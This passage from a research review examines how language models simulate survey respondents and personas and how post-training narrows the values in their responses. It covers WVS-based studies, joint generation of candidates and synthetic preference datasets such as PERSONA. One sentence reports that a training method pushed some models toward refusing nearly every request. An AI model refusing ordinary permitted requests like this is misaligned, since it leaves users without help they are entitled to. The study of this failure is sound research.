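The detailed personas had the strongest flattening in all eight combinations of model and survey, but also the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from people in six of them. They would therefore have looked like the best choice if judged only by how close each country's answers were to the real ones. With Qwen3.5-27B on the WVS questions, their divergence was 0.085, compared with 0.123 for the Persona Hub-style personas and 0.247 for the country labels.

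Real countries differ from each other much less than the models differ from people. On the six WVS questions, the divergence between real countries was 0.022, while a typical simulated country was 0.235 away from its real counterpart. Giving every country the same average answers would produce only about a tenth of the error that the models make. A developer who picks the method with the lowest error is therefore mostly selecting for accuracy on what all countries have in common.

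A CDP near 100 percent doesn't guarantee quality either. The best WVS result, 99 percent, came from Gemma-3-4B with Persona Hub-style personas, but its answers were almost three times as far from people's as those of Qwen3.5-27B, which had a CDP of 61 percent. Opposite errors also cancelled out in the 99 percent figure, since the simulated divergence was less than half its real size for Australia and nearly double for Kenya. CDP is best used alongside a measure of accuracy and a check that the countries come out in the right order. All the prompts were in English, and they covered only a small part of the survey, six questions in six countries.

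### Agreement within countries

CDP compares countries and gives little information about how much the people within each one disagree. Ziaei (2026) measured that disagreement directly in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*. Models answered six WVS questions as real respondents from twelve countries. Each respondent's description was about 60 words long and included their religion, trust in others and rough position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones, and 0 means they are all the same.

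Ziaei followed one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through the stages of training that turn it into a chatbot called Tulu 3, whose developers published a version after each stage. The Western countries here are Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States:

| Stage | All twelve | Western | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to continue text | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
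| After learning from example answers | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preference pairs | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, further trained on WVS answers | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The original model's answers were somewhat too varied, and equally so for Western and other countries. Half of this spread disappeared when the model learned from example answers, and a gap between the two groups appeared at the same stage. General training on preference pairs restored a little of the spread, so it was not the main cause of the loss in this model.

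The last row comes from Ziaei's own training, which used preference pairs made from real WVS answers. This training raised the share of answers the model predicted correctly from 49.7 to 57.9 percent but further reduced the spread, which was only 11 percent of the real spread in Nigeria and 87 percent in the United Kingdom. Preference data from real people can thus still produce a model that underrepresents their disagreement, because predicting the most common answer improves accuracy. Always predicting each country's most common answer would have been correct 63.2 percent of the time, with no spread.

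One question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model trained on WVS answers and GPT-4o both predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents who had been asked. Actual answers from Kenya averaged 3.44 and varied widely. Predicting 1 for everyone misrepresents what people in Kenya think and removes differences both between and within countries, although a developer may well want a chatbot to give only that answer in its own voice.

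Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model has to give one best guess per person, because 60 words don't determine anyone's answers. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser would retain about 0.31 of the spread on average. Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below that. Making the model's choices more random, up to the standard setting, raised the overall figure only from 0.50 to 0.51. Asking GPT-4o how likely each answer was, then drawing one at random in those proportions, was more promising. This restored variation on the question about wife-beating but reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points.

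### How flattening within groups looks like caricature between them

Too little disagreement within groups also makes group membership seem more important than it is. In the earlier example, country explains 10 percent of the variance, with 0.1 between countries and 0.9 within them. If a model gets every national average right but halves the standard deviation within each country, the variance within countries falls to 0.225. Country then explains 0.1/0.325, or 31 percent. Someone looking only at that share would conclude that the model stereotypes nationalities, even though every national average is correct.

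In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had two Claude and two Llama models answer 16 WVS questions as people from 63 countries, and ten questions from the US General Social Survey as Americans. They found this kind of exaggeration for nearly every combination of question and group, with the group explaining more of the variation among simulated people than among real ones. In the American survey, political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent in the models' answers.

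Lower variance within groups can't be the whole explanation, because the models also made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. The more capable models exaggerated these gaps at least as much as the smallest one, Llama-3.1-8B.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a simple table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the WVS questions, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Their personas consisted of age group, sex, education, type of settlement and country, so they were closer to Chae and colleagues' country labels than to the detailed personas. Both studies therefore indicate that a model given a few facts about someone tends to put too much weight on them.

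### A persona for every combination of values

One way to prevent a model from leaving out unusual people is to specify every combination of values in advance, as Greco and colleagues did with their 93,312 personas. They chose ten variables based on the WVS and gave each between two and four levels. Religiosity, national pride and happiness have four levels, trust has two, and the other six, such as attitudes to gender equality and to outsiders, have three. Multiplying these gives

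4³ × 2 × 3⁶ = 93,312

The grid includes people whom a survey of 1,200 would almost certainly miss, such as someone who is deeply religious, considers abortion and divorce always justifiable, distrusts strangers and takes part in protests. Few methods would give better support coverage on these ten variables.

But the grid's personas are not distributed like a real population. Each level of a variable gets the same number of personas, so a quarter of them are "not at all happy", a far larger share than surveys find. The variables are also unrelated to each other, so very religious personas are as likely to find abortion always justifiable as never justifiable. And because every combination occurs exactly once, a set of values shared by millions of people has a single persona, which cannot show how those people differ on other questions. Greco and colleagues accept that the grid covers possible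 combinations without reflecting how probable they are, and they plan to consider reweighting it. That would be difficult to do precisely, since the latest complete wave of the WVS has only about one respondent per combination.

The personas cover every combination of the ten values, but the details that the grid left to the model were heavily skewed. The model placed 17.5 percent of the personas in the United States and 8.7 percent in Poland, but only 3.3 percent in India and 0.2 percent in China. Almost 68 percent were in their thirties and 31 percent in their forties. There were almost no old people, with only 0.03 percent, or about 28 personas, in their sixties.

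A further problem is that the model picked a country that seemed plausible for each set of values. If it assigned most of the secular, trusting combinations to Sweden, a developer who selected the Swedish personas would get a caricature of Swedes, even though the full grid is balanced.

The mismatch between individuals and national averages is one reason to discount the personas' wide spread on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Another is that the instructions already specified happiness, trust, national pride and most of the other things the map's ten questions measure. A model told that a persona is very happy and trusts most people only has to repeat this for the persona to land on the self-expression side. The spread therefore mainly shows that the model followed its instructions. Two other models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, produced broadly similar spreads.

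A comparison with 36 other WVS questions is more informative, although some of them overlap with the instructions too. Greco and colleagues grouped the personas by continent, education and urban or rural residence, and compared each group's answers with those of real people. The average match was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and the other two models did about as well. But there is no score for the same model without personas, so it isn't clear how much the personas contributed. The grid also spreads answers fairly evenly over each scale, so they can never be extremely far from the real ones. The model also made the groups very unequal in size, putting 35 percent of the personas among university-educated Europeans living in cities.

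### Personas of American respondents

The studies so far mostly compare one kind of persona with another. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested whether a persona helps at all. Using the 2,596 Americans in wave 7 of the WVS, they had two small models answer 31 questions with and without a description of each respondent. Each description gave up to eight facts, such as age, education, income, religion and ethnicity.

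| | Correct without a persona | Correct with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would have been right 27.3 percent of the time. The models' answers therefore reflected something about Americans in general, but giving the models eight facts about a particular American barely improved their accuracy. The same was true when near misses received partial credit.

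Adding personas barely changed accuracy on most questions, but it made a few much easier or harder to predict. The largest changes tended to occur in small groups. For the 13 respondents who had never had a job, Llama's accuracy dropped from 39.2 to 30.6 percent. With so few people, much of that drop could be chance, but researchers are also most tempted to use simulated respondents for groups this small. Personas did not consistently improve accuracy for larger groups. Llama was right 33.7 percent of the time for Black respondents without personas and 33.9 percent with them, and it remained more accurate for white respondents.

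Both models are small by current standards, so stronger ones may use the descriptions better. Some questions may not benefit from any description. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest that personas are most useful when a question divides people. When nearly everyone agrees, the model's default answer is usually already right, and extra facts can only make it less accurate. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that descriptions of a person's values, derived from survey answers, consistently gave smaller errors than demographic descriptions.

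### How many real people have a simulated counterpart

Average accuracy doesn't reveal whether some kinds of people are missing altogether. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested this with the same American WVS sample. They treated a person's answers to 100 questions as a single profile and looked for the most similar simulated profile. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, concentrates on the people who are hardest to match:

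coverage gap = distance within which 95% of real people find a simulated match / distance within which 95% find another real person

A second sample of real people scores 1.00. Six language models simulated 100 respondents for each of 730 demographic groups, for example women in their thirties, and Kumagae and Kaneko compared them with two kinds of fake respondent made without a language model:

| Source of the 100 respondents | Coverage gap |
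|---|---|
| Other real people | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of how pairs of answers go together | 1.04 |
| Each answer drawn at random from the group's real answers | 1.16 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 |
| The same six, adjusted so that each question's totals are right | 1.13–1.15 |

The language models covered real people less well than fake respondents whose answers to different questions were unrelated. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the fake respondents were based on the same people they had to match. But the adjusted models had the same advantage and still did only slightly better than the fake respondents. As in the Lithuanian study, correct totals for each question did not make the individual respondents realistic.

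The respondents simulated by Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma and Gemini Flash-Lite resembled common kinds of people and left out the rest. The other three models also missed people, but their respondents clustered less closely around typical profiles. On a second American survey, about elections, they produced many respondents unlike anyone in the human sample.

Generating more respondents helps only a little. With 10,000 per group instead of 100, three of the models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while the random answers had a gap of 1.00. If the trend continued, these models would need at least half a million simulated people to cover 100 real ones as well as another 100 real people would. Showing a model all of a respondent's earlier answers, instead of up to three, reduced the gap in every case, but never to the statistical model's level. Kumagae and Kaneko also tried GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro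 on some of the groups, and neither did as well as the statistical model.

### Subgroups within Singapore

Support coverage and realistic spread also matter for groups within a country. Singapore is a useful test because its ethnic and religious groups are large enough to compare. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided Singapore's 2,012 WVS respondents into 98 overlapping subgroups, such as Chinese Buddhists or Malays aged 35 to 44, and had models predict each subgroup's most common answer to each of 214 questions.

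All the subgroups had the same most common answer to 49 of the questions. They disagreed most about religion, but they also differed sharply on some economic questions. People aged 25 to 34 most often answered 5 out of 10 when asked whether taxing the rich to help the poor is essential to democracy, while those over 65 most often answered 10.

GPT-4.1 was right 57.4 percent of the time across 48 subgroups, and seven smaller open-weight models averaged 45 percent. The models tended to do better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Before extra training, the smaller models were right 38 percent of the time for Malays aged 35 to 44 and 49 percent for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24.

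Tan and colleagues then trained the smaller models on the answers of the other 50 subgroups. Average accuracy on the 48 subgroups left out of training rose to about 62 percent, so the models could combine what they had learned about, say, an age group and a religion. But the models improved only slightly at explaining a persona's view in their own words. When another model compared their replies with GPT-4.1's, the share it judged closer to the subgroup's real values rose by about two percentage points.

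Tan and colleagues also report that training made the models less fair by one measure. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst predicted subgroups narrowed, but the relative gap in average error widened, from 28 to 34 percent of the worst subgroup's error. Across the combinations of age and ethnicity, the worst subgroup's average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the scale, and the best subgroup's fell from 0.232 to 0.145. The absolute gap shrank slightly and no subgroup's error rose, but the best predicted subgroups improved proportionally more.

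A larger problem is that the models learned one answer per subgroup for each question, and the prompt asked for a "typical" Singaporean. A model with a perfect score would give every Malay Muslim the same answer to a question, even if Malay Muslims are almost evenly divided on it.

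## Model-written responses compared with human choices in five countries

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether preference data covers human values by having people in five countries choose among responses. People in every country chose responses with a wide mix of values, but the responses that 21 models wrote in English were mostly at one end of the range. When a model wrote four candidate responses independently, the set usually contained no response with traditional values for people to choose.

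### People choosing among prepared responses

The survey firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four short responses to each. Half of the Indian participants read the prompts and responses in English and half in Hindi, while participants elsewhere read them in their own country's language.

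Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four responses, one of which was its default. The researchers picked the other three from responses it had written to express different values, choosing two at opposite ends of a value axis and one that was balanced. The axis came from the Inglehart–Welzel map for 70 percent of the prompts and concerned gender roles or individualism for the rest.

On the traditional to secular-rational axis, a traditional choice scores 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1. A person's score is the average across their choices, so someone who chose one secular-rational, one balanced and two traditional responses would get 0.375. The other axis works the same way, from survival (0) to self-expression (1).

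In all five countries, the scores centred near 0.5 and spread widely in both directions. The countries hardly differed, although the same two axes separate countries clearly in the World Values Survey. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect the countries were similar because the prompts were everyday and non-political. If so, a match with the map is weak evidence about preferences on prompts like these.

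Some of the spread must be noise, because each person's score is based on very few choices. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. If the default was equally popular on all prompts and both axes had the same number of prompts, an average American had fewer than three scored choices per axis. If people made three choices at random, about 30 percent of them would score below 0.2 or above 0.8. The evidence for real differences would be stronger if people who chose the traditional response to one prompt also tended to choose it on others.

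Leaving the default out was reasonable because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it gave people two options at that end and only one at the other. With the default included, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a sizeable group in every country stayed on the survival side, and the traditional axis remained balanced.

### What the 41 percent figure measures

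The 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama models, wrote free responses to the same prompts, 20 times each. GPT-4o then judged whether each response was more or less secular-rational, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced response people had seen. For the hand-labelled responses, its judgments matched the researchers' labels 80 to 84 percent of the time on the traditional/secular-rational axis and 88 to 91 percent on the survival/self-expression axis.

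In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational side of one axis and the self-expression side of the other. Zhang, Milli and colleagues took the lowest model score on each axis and found that only 41 percent of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59 percent were more traditional, or closer to survival values, than any of the models.

The 59 percent figure shows that the models fall to one side of the human centre. It doesn't mean that 59 percent of people dislike what the models write, since Americans chose the default response far more often than the 25 percent expected from random picking. It is also weak evidence of how strongly people hold their values. If the lowest model scores were exactly 0.5 and everyone chose at random three times per axis, about 40 percent would still reach both thresholds.

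The method probably exaggerates how far the models' responses lean to one side. The judge had to pick a direction almost every time, so a plain paragraph about the Normans that mentioned neither faith nor family could count as secular-rational. People also chose from prewritten responses, and one of the three that were scored was traditional, while the models wrote their own. If people had written their own answers, many might have left out religion and family too. But the prewritten options can't have created the whole pattern, because in a preliminary study about 200 people in each country wrote some of their preferred responses, and the two axes stood out as the clearest differences among them.

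In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned much the same way as in English, but somewhat less strongly. In Hindi, some models moved to the traditional and survival side. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's English introduction to an essay on Wikipedia praised inclusivity and civic engagement, while its Hindi introduction emphasised free access, accuracy and saving time. A developer who samples only in English therefore misses some of the variation that the same models produce in other languages.

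A chatbot has to give a default answer, and a mildly secular one may suit more people than any alternative, so the secular lean isn't necessarily a fault in the product. It matters more when the same responses become the candidates in preference data, because that data is supposed to show who would have preferred a different answer.

### Responses that nobody could choose

Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," and all four candidate replies are secular. A religious person who wanted a reply that draws on faith can only pick the best written one. That choice will look the same in the data as a secular person's, so recruiting more religious people wouldn't help.

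Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how often this happens by having models produce sets of four, which is usually the most that people see when they choose. They compared independent sampling with a single request for four responses "that represent diverse values". The request didn't name any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Averaged over the models:

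| The set contains at least one | Four independent responses | Four written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional response | 15% | 60% |
| Survival response | 30% | 53% |

If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional response, finding one in 15 percent of sets would mean that about 4 percent of single responses were traditional. A developer would then need about 23 independent responses to have the same chance of finding a traditional one as with four joint responses.

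For example, when GPT-4o was given the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" and sampled four times independently, it answered each time with a version of "Of course! What's on your mind?" When it wrote four responses together, one welcomed the chat, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested working for just five minutes, and the last remarked that life isn't all about productivity.

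Candidate responses need to cover the range of values people hold much more than they need to match how common each value is. Making a quarter of the candidates traditional doesn't make a quarter of people choose them, because the proportions in the preference data come from the choices. Those proportions reflect human values only when the choosers are people, or something that chooses as they do.

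A model asked to express different values may also write stereotypes of them. One of Llama's joint responses to the procrastinator began, "As someone who values productivity". When the researchers later collected data with this method, they told the model to avoid such openings. A religious person might reject a clichéd religious consolation, and the data would then suggest that religious people prefer secular replies. The judge could miss the problem because stereotyped responses are the easiest to recognise as traditional. Some of the rise from 15 to 60 percent may therefore come from responses that few traditional people would want. To find out how many of the responses are like this, researchers could have people with traditional values write some of the candidates, then check how often others with those values choose them over the model's.

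### Why post-training narrows a model's responses

Mode collapse mostly sets in during post-training, when a model that so far only continues text learns from example answers and then from preferences.

In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the people who judge the responses. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. The researchers tested whether this affects preference data using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair had been rated equally correct, but people tended to rate the more predictable one, meaning the one a model without post-training gave a higher probability, as more helpful.

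A reward model fitted to such ratings learns

reward = quality + α × log(original probability)

where α is the strength of the preference for predictable text. During training, a second number, β, sets how strongly the developer holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. Among responses of equal quality, the best achievable result is then

new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

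Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so common responses become more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose that 80 percent of the original model's responses would advise the user with the job offer abroad to go, 20 percent would advise staying, and nobody judges either answer to be better. With γ = 2, the shares become 94 and 6 percent. With γ = 4, less than half a percent of responses advise staying.

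The ratings support a positive α, although predictable text may also be clearer, even when responses are equally correct. But a positive α can't explain variety lost before preference training starts. In Ziaei's tests, the main loss came while the model was learning from example answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of a model that went through the same three stages with different data. One lost most of its variety while learning from examples, and the other during preference training. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), the variety of OLMo-2-7B's responses fell at every stage. Collapse isn't inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary more than their target, depending on the dataset. The choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as the method.

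### Why a higher temperature varies words more than values

Raising the temperature, the usual way to get more varied output, mostly produces different wordings of the same conclusion. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token (a word or part of one). At temperature 1 the model picks tokens with the probabilities it has learned, and at higher settings it picks unlikely tokens more often. For example, advice to take the job abroad can begin with "Congratulations", "What a difficult decision" or "I understand", but all three openings usually lead to the same recommendation.

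Raising the temperature far enough to change the conclusion also damages the text, because the extra randomness applies to every word. If each word had a 1 percent chance of being badly wrong, only 13 percent of 200-word responses would contain no such errors.

The evidence fits this explanation. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared temperatures from zero to one and found no steady increase in the range of values as temperature rose. According to *Intent Factored Generation*, methods that work token by token often just paraphrase the same response. Its remedy is to have the model first choose a few keywords or a summary, with more randomness at that step, and then write the response. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the variety of meaning fell during post-training while the variety of wording held steady or rose.

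In joint generation, by contrast, the model sees its earlier responses when it writes the next, and repeating one would ignore the instruction to vary them. Mode collapse also does less harm here, because the most typical answer to a request for four different responses is a varied list. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also ask for a probability with each response. When they asked directly for the name of a US state, models kept returning a few such as California and Texas, but the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out for all fifty were close to how often each appears in a large collection of web text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same contrast. In one of its tests, a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of runs, far from the target it had been given.

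With this method, poems, stories and jokes were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as with direct requests. The list probably matters more than the probabilities, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares this method with asking for all the answers at once without probabilities. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possible answers when it only listed them and 87 percent when it also gave probabilities. Llama 8B did about equally well both ways.

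Even a perfect recovery of the original model's probabilities would reproduce what people write online, which isn't the same as what they value.

### Several models and newer models

Using several models added little variety to the candidate responses in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users. They drew 50 responses per model and request at temperature 1 and measured the similarity of the responses' embeddings, where 1 means identical. Average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases for responses from the same model, and between 0.71 and 0.82 for responses from different models. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

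*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) supplies a baseline needed to interpret these figures. The only baseline Jiang and colleagues had given was the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, pairs of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The models do repeat themselves, but less than one would conclude from the raw similarities alone.

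Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models wrote about a river in 80.5 percent of responses, and a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805. Newer models therefore still give very similar responses. How much they differ from people is unknown, because the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

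The strongest rewordings of the request cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and more of the responses became impossible to classify.

Although none of these experiments measured values, they help explain why Zhang, Milli and colleagues got so little variety from pooling models when they turned to training.

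### Training on candidates that hardly differ

For PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 models and chose among their responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used its prompts because many conversations concern values and the participants are unusually varied. They prepared three sets of candidate responses: the original responses from the 21 models, four that Llama-3.3-70B wrote independently, and four that Llama wrote together.

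A GPT-4o judge then replaced the human choosers and always picked the response that best expressed one value, such as the most traditional. The researchers trained two Llama models on its choices and had the same judge compare their responses with the untrained model's. A win rate of 50 percent means that training achieved nothing. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model after it had learned from the chosen responses and then from preference pairs:

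| Value to learn | One model, independent | 21 models | One model, four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The judge's preferences were the same in every column, so the differences come from the candidate responses. Having one model write four responses together was much more useful than having 21 models write separately. Across four training methods, two models and four values, the responses written together gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was the smaller model with ten examples of survival choices in its instructions and no further training.

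When the candidate responses hardly differed, one training method also pushed models that were supposed to learn traditional or survival values towards refusing requests. Some of the models with the loosest limits on how far training could change them ended up answering "no" to almost everything.

Using one judge for both steps keeps its mistakes from spoiling the comparison. Its accuracy on 120 hand-labelled pairs was 86 percent for the traditional axis and 78 percent for the survival axis. But people also care about length, tone and accuracy, so a judge that always picks the most traditional response is far more consistent than any person. Real choices would carry a weaker signal, and the gains from joint generation would probably be smaller.

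The experiments are also limited to two axes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues consider the failure of independent sampling their strong result, because a model that can't learn even these two well-known differences from the data is unlikely to learn subtler ones. They consider the success of joint generation weaker evidence, because it might not extend to other values. For example, none of the experiments tests whether candidates differ in how much weight they give to achievement or benevolence.

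### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then collected human choices on jointly written candidates. Their Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66 percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, almost all in English. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the candidates in Community Alignment, so it is still synthetic preference data, although people made every choice. The first message of each conversation got three jointly written responses and one default response, and each later message got four jointly written responses.

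At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the data includes their disagreements. Most public preference data doesn't, because only one person judged each pair or the developers merged several judgements into one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites research on two datasets with several judges per example. More than 30 percent of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were plain mistakes.

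The participants are less representative than those in the YouGov survey. Among the Indian participants, 69 percent were men, 74 percent were under 35 and about 82 percent had completed higher education. Everyone needed some English to follow the instructions, and many people over 55 struggled with the software. The researchers also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education.

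The prompts may matter as much. Llama wrote the prompts that many participants shared, under instructions to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights. Participants also wrote their own prompts and were encouraged to raise religion, family or politics, but usually only one person judged each of these, so disagreement is easiest to measure on the Llama-written prompts, which are less likely to provoke it.

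### Conflicts that a choice hides

Even when the candidate responses vary, people's choices don't show why they made them. PRISM also asked its 1,500 participants to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49 percent of them, and no other value reached 25 percent.

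People meant different things by "truthful". Some wanted to see every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a few wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. On a question about vaccines, someone who trusts experts and someone who distrusts them could choose opposite responses and both say they had picked the truthful one.

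Other wishes conflict directly. Of the 15 percent who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57 percent wanted it and 33 percent rejected it. Of the 11 percent who mentioned limits on what an AI may say, 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent did not. Giving each response a single score would favour the larger group in both cases.

Traditional values rarely came up. The annotator found a wish for devoutness in only five answers and for honouring elders in one. Religious differences may matter only for certain requests, such as the one about a loss, and people may not think of them when considering chatbots in general. The participants were also English-speaking online workers, who may be less religious than most people. The sorting was partly subjective, and two human annotators agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

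Many answers included conditions, such as that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked" or should avoid abusive language unless someone requests it. Preference pairs could capture such a rule only if the same person judged similar responses both with and without the request.

People also don't always choose what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 50 of the conversations and found 12 with factual claims. Nine of those 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the participant had chosen the response with the most mistakes. Training on those choices would reward the errors, even though participants asked for truthfulness most.

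## Preference pairs generated for synthetic personas

When a model writes both responses and decides which one a persona prefers, no human choice enters the preference data. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile et al., 2024) presents an early dataset of this kind for 1,586 imaginary Americans. Its pairs are useful for comparing training methods, but the checks on them mainly show that people and models imagine the personas in similar ways. Later datasets have a closer connection to real people, either because real users tried the trained model or because the preferences are based on survey answers.

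### From persona to preference pair

Each persona starts from the census record of a real person. Castricato and colleagues added personality scores drawn from human data, and core values, quirks and mannerisms from a handmade list. GPT-4 threw out about 8.5 percent of the profiles as inconsistent and wrote the open-ended parts of the rest, such as lifestyle. The personas include a 73-year-old retired manager and liberal Democrat who was born in the Philippines and likes gardening, and a ten-year-old girl who is "too young to have political views".

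Of these traits, the values have the weakest link to real people. A hand-made list limits which values can appear, and no survey determined how often each one does. The published list of 33 attributes includes ideology, politics and religion but not core values, so it's unclear how much core values shaped the finished personas.

Castricato and colleagues took their prompts from PRISM, keeping 3,868 of its 8,011, mainly questions that GPT-4 classified as controversial. They then gave each persona 200 of these at random, for a total of 317,200 pairs. Random assignment prevents a model from learning to link a topic with whichever group raises it most, which could happen in training on the choices of PRISM's participants, because they picked their own topics.

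Suppose the retired manager's prompt asks whether adults should support their parents financially. GPT-4 first answers without seeing her persona description. It then reads the description, criticises the answer from her point of view and rewrites it without mentioning her traits. The dataset records the rewrite as preferred and the original answer as rejected.

No persona ever prefers the default answer. Americans in the YouGov survey usually did prefer it, though nobody had tailored the alternatives to them. Each persona gets its own rewrite of the default answer, so although about 80 personas share each prompt, the data contains no case of two personas choosing differently between the same two responses.

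Length is another problem. GPT-4 was told that every persona prefers short answers and that the rewrite must be shorter than the original. If it followed these instructions, the preferred response is nearly always the shorter one, and a model could do well on the dataset by learning to be brief.

### What the role-play checks measured

Castricato and colleagues tested whether personas prefer the rewrites by having GPT-4 choose as each persona, and it chose the rewrite 96 percent of the time. But GPT-4 had also written the responses, so the result shows that its choices match its own predictions of what a persona would want, or possibly just that it tends to choose the shorter answer.

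They also recruited 80 people online and gave each of them one of 20 personas to imitate. Each person answered ten questions, with instructions to choose as the persona would and not by their own preferences. For each persona, the researchers took the majority choice of three participants and compared it with the models' choices using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

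GPT-4's values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If chance agreement is 50 percent, these values correspond to GPT-4 and the participants making the same choice 80 to 90 percent of the time. Castricato and colleagues describe this agreement as high, but they also report that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more than GPT-4 did.

These figures measure agreement about a described character. A 25-year-old who imagines an elderly Filipino American woman has to rely on general ideas about such women, and a model may have learned the same ideas from text. If they share a stereotype, they will agree whether or not it is true. Suppose 60 percent of the real women who fit the description prefer the first response. If the model and every participant guess that the described woman would choose it, they agree perfectly, but the model is wrong about 40 percent of the real women. Taking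 the majority choice also hides any doubt among the participants.

A better test would compare real people's own choices with those of a model given their profiles. *PRISM-X* (2026) sets up its simulated users this way. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared real and simulated preferences about design. Detailed personas didn't systematically improve the simulated preferences, and the gap grew with more complex material. The models' reasons also differed from people's even when their choices matched.

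Castricato and colleagues designed PERSONA as a test bed, and it can still serve that purpose. PRISM's participants can't judge the responses of every new model, but simulated personas can, under the same conditions each time. In one such comparison, models given no information about the persona produced a suitably personalised answer only about 5 percent of the time. Models did best when they first summarised the parts of the persona relevant to the question. A training method that can't learn the preferences of these consistent personas will probably have trouble learning those of real people too. Success with the personas is weaker evidence of how a method would perform with people, and the dataset can't be used to estimate how many Americans would prefer a given response. Castricato and colleagues warn that the feedback may not match real preferences and that the personas represent only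 the United States.

### A synthetic dataset tested on real users

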